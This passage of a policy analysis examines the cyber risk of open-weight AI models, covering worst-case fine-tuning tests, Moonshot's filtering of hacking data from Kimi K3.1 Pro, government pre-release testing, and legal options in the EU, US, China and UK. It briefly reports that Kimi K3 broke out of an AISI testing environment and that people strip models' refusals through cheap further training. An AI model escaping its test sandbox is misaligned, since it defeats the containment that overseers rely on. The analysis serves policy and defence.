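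Tse and colleagues also tie scrutiny to a model's ability, and reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for releases that exceed the best closed models. That threshold is too high for cyber risk. Open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones in AISI's tests, so a model could fall below the threshold and still give criminals much more help than the models they can download now.

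The comparison should also use a baseline from a fixed date, so that small increases cannot accumulate unnoticed. If each release adds three points of uplift and the limit is ten, no release exceeds the limit when compared with the one before it, but the fourth reaches twelve points when compared with the fixed baseline. Its developer could fairly object that withholding it would prevent only three of those points, because the other nine are already public. Crossing the limit should therefore lead to closer testing, and the decision to withhold the model should depend on the results.

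## What developers and governments can do before and after release

Before a model's weights are public, only the developer and the people it gives access to can test them, and in most countries the developer alone decides what to do about the results. After publication, governments have to act on the companies that host the model, the criminals who use it, or the systems those criminals attack.

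### Worst-case testing by the developer

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as good at hacking as they could make it, and it still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, o3 was below "High", the level of ability at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High.

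Few criminals could train a model as well as OpenAI's own staff, so this is better evidence than a test of the released version. But it goes out of date, because attackers can use later training methods and agent software. In the model card, OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could already do, but only for biology. The question mattered for hacking too, because gpt-oss outscored DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in CAISI's Cybench tests.

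Under OpenAI's approach, a developer would withhold a model's weights if a retrained copy reached High. The test was precise enough for gpt-oss because gpt-oss fell short of another model that was itself below High. Current open-weight models have no such margin. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its closed model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber ability as a precaution, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched that model on narrow tasks. A developer applying the same rule to GLM-5.2 would probably have had to keep it closed, even before any further training.

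### Removing cyber material from training

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. When it launched the model in October 2026, the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and simulated practice environments while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data.

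That drop of 9.5 percentage points gives little protection. The unfiltered version had about 2.2 times the odds of success, or roughly 140 points on CAISI's ability scale. American models gained about 58 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the filtering might set a model back by two or three months. A criminal could also try again. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

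The drop might even be due to chance. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's results, including 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 57.1% for GLM-5.3. All four scores match whole numbers of problems out of 21 (17, 19, 18 and 12), so the test may have only 21 problems, and the model may have solved just two fewer with filtering. With one attempt at each problem, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 percentage points either way. By the formula used earlier for human trials, reliably detecting a drop of this size would take about 200 problems, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same ones.

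There is also reason to expect a small effect from the filtering, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, according to ITHome. Unless Moonshot had already filtered K3's training text, K3.1 Pro started with all of K3's hacking knowledge, and the filtering could only limit what the further training added.

Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. K3.1 Pro's score is more than twice Kimi K3's in July. It is also close to the average for the closed models that could, at that time, use about half of the benchmark's flaws to take full control of the target. If Moonshot's test set-up was comparable to the institutes', K3.1 Pro may be able to exploit many of those flaws too, despite the filtering.

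Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, as promised. As of early December, nobody appears to have published an independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Such a test would show how dangerous the model is, but not how much the filtering helped, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. Moonshot could let AISI test both versions, and then give both the same further training in hacking. If the gap in hacking ability closed after a few days of training, the filtering would hinder beginners at most, and only until someone uploaded a retrained copy.

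The company said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that standard, since several closed models score higher. But the standard is too lenient, for the same reason that Tse and colleagues' threshold for the most intensive testing is too lenient.

Other Chinese developers have also become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Withholding the weights works much better than filtering, but it also denies them to defenders.

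### Government testing before publication

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot then published them. The institutes could have warned network defenders if the results had been alarming, but they had no power to delay the release.

Their tests would also have been too imprecise to justify a delay in a borderline case. Suppose a government asked developers to hold back any model that completed The Last Ones in at least five of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach that threshold by chance about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time. With 40 runs and a threshold of 20, those error rates would drop to less than 1% and about 7%.

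Forty runs at GLM-5.2's price per run would cost less than $2,000, so a month's notice from the developer would improve the accuracy of these tests more than a larger budget would.

The testers also need secure facilities. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, although it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

### What the law allows

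#### European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, chiefly writing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute them. Exempt developers must still follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data.

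The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The strictest European duties should therefore apply to at least some Chinese models.

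Some open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company selling access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it bills more than $20 million a year. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with such conditions.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks and, taking into account how they release the model, use safeguards that withstand tampering such as further training. Trained refusals on a downloadable model cannot meet that requirement,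 so a developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without them. But the companies set their own limits for acceptable risk, so no particular score on a hacking test requires anyone to act.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself and to ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but it does not approve models before release. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission real influence only over companies with European customers. A developer that complies still cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

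The rules also don't cover most people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Modifying a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that. Özcan and colleagues conclude that existing rules are not suited to models that can't be withdrawn after release.

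#### United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

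The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which the arrangement applies. Hacking ability is a more relevant trigger than training computation. But because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it is precise enough or which open-weight models would exceed the threshold.

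Chinese open-weight models will not go through this process, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, which describes a private White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August. The practical loss may be small, since CAISI can download a Chinese model as soon as it is public and tested Kimi K3 even earlier without any such framework. How the government will treat American open-weight models is less clear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the review should cover them, because publishing weights should not reduce a company's duty to limit foreseeable harm.

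The US government has used export law to stop access to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department had withdrawn the directive by early July, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心.

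Export law is a weaker basis for stopping an American company from publishing weights, because American controls generally do not cover technology freely available to the public. A January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of very large models explicitly exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. No public federal rule now requires a developer to get permission before releasing weights, although the directive to Anthropic shows that the government may create one at short notice.

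When the developer is Chinese, the US can mainly make that developer's next model harder to build. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the US government would almost certainly put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. Losing access to American chips might delay a developer's next model, but the weights it has already published would stay online.

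#### China

Of the four, only China has proposed requiring a licence to publish weights. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. According to ChinaTalk, a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

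So far only a registration requirement is in force. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's analysis from 17 November, stresses that the bans and licences are still proposals and that registration is not a licence. Exporters must tell the commerce ministry who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose, as etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) explains. These details are hard to give for a file that anyone can download. DeepSeek and MiniMax have nevertheless completed the registration process, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

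The Chinese government does not seem to want to stop most releases. In a statement reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source AI, with almost no waiting, and said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The licence would still let officials block a release if they changed their minds. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

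The draft's size thresholds are poor measures of cyber risk. In September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, yet it has fewer than two trillion parameters, and no Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶ calculations. Officials could therefore cover GLM-5.3 only through a top-ten ranking or the separate item on finding flaws. Rankings are also unreliable triggers, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' sessions, but placed 13th overall, outside the top ten.

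The proposal may have encouraged Chinese developers to limit their models' hacking abilities, but it cannot fully explain Moonshot's decision. The company announced its filtered model eight days after the draft appeared, so it must have begun the work earlier. Moonshot may have anticipated the rules, since Uren had reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions.

#### United Kingdom

Britain's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order anyone to delay a release. The closest existing criminal law is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. A prosecutor might use it against someone who removes a model's refusals and advertises the modified model to criminals. It would be much harder to use against the developer of a general-purpose model, who can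 point to millions of lawful users, especially if that developer is in Beijing.

A British or American official who learned that a Chinese company was about to publish a very dangerous model could therefore ask the company to wait, ask the Chinese government to intervene, or warn defenders. Warning defenders is the only option that does not require someone else's agreement.

### Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers

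The size of the best open-weight models gives governments some leverage after release. ITHome puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. Even the compressed version would need 18 data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most criminals would have to rent machines or buy access from a company that runs the model.

Governments could require cloud companies to verify customers' identities, keep records of use and investigate reports of abuse. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024. Such checks would restore some of the oversight that developers of closed models have. They would not stop criminals who hijack other people's servers, and some criminals would move to hosts in countries without the rule. Logging every conversation would remove the privacy that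 leads hospitals and banks to choose open models, so it would be better to record only who rented which machine and when, and to require more records only during an investigation.

Moonshot's licence requires the largest companies selling access to K3.1 Pro to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which could also make monitoring a condition. Small hosts need no agreement, though, and a criminal would presumably prefer one of those.

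A website that distributes models could take down copies advertised for crime or require users to identify themselves before downloading copies modified not to refuse requests. Either measure would mostly slow down beginners, since anyone who already has the file can share it elsewhere. Taking down every copy modified this way would also hurt defenders, who may need a model that does not refuse to analyse attack code.

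The government could reasonably require customer checks once a model completes an attack on an undefended network even occasionally, as Kimi K3 did in one of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the true rate is 2% or 40%, but that uncertainty matters less for customer checks than for a decision to withhold weights. If the test was misleading, some customers will face unnecessary identity checks, which the government can drop later.

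Testers can check whether someone has removed a model's refusals, though not why, by comparing how many malicious requests the modified copy and the original refuse. Current tests are precise enough for this. If an original refused 27 of the 30 requests in CAISI's test and a copy refused three, chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

### Investigatory powers

Police and intelligence agencies need other methods when a criminal runs a model privately. RUSI argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models, and build the necessary relationships, guidance and skills, before criminal use of these models becomes routine. Criminal use may already be outpacing these preparations. Ding and Anderson report that in October the security company CrowdStrike described hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

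The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates how British agencies intercept messages, obtain communications records and break into suspects' devices. If a suspect used a closed model, investigators can ask its developer for the suspect's records. If the suspect used a hosted open model, they first have to work out which of many hosts was involved, and that host may be abroad. If the model ran on the suspect's own hardware, they have to seize the machine or get a warrant to enter it remotely. Guidance could settle in advance whether a conversation with a hosted model counts as a communication under the Act, and what a host has to hand over.

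Test results should not trigger these powers, because a model's high score is not evidence that any particular person has committed a crime. The results can help agencies decide when to train investigators and which models' traces to study. A rough ranking is enough for this, and AISI and CAISI already provide one.

### Faster patching

Faster patching works no matter where a model's developer is based. Uren reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The median time to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting is 43 days, so most organisations are far too slow.

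Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse under the US Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. Tom's Hardware reports that the clearinghouse is meant to work with AI companies and with operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Confirming flaws centrally would save the most work for small organisations and volunteer maintainers. Unless the clearinghouse also pays for staff, it will not help a hospital that has no one to install the patches.

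Developers can help defenders before releasing a model. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights. This gives defenders time to prepare for that particular model. The notice is useful only if organisations have enough time to repair the flaws, and a developer could delay release until they have repaired the most serious ones.

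ExploitBench is well suited to deciding when to shorten patching deadlines because its tasks start from a published fix. If an open-weight model takes full control in even a few tasks, organisations should assume that criminals can turn a newly published fix into an attack within days. Kimi K3 never took full control, but Moonshot's own score for K3.1 Pro suggests that K3.1 Pro may have done so. AISI or CAISI could check by running the benchmark on the published weights, though organisations that can patch sooner have little reason to wait for that test.
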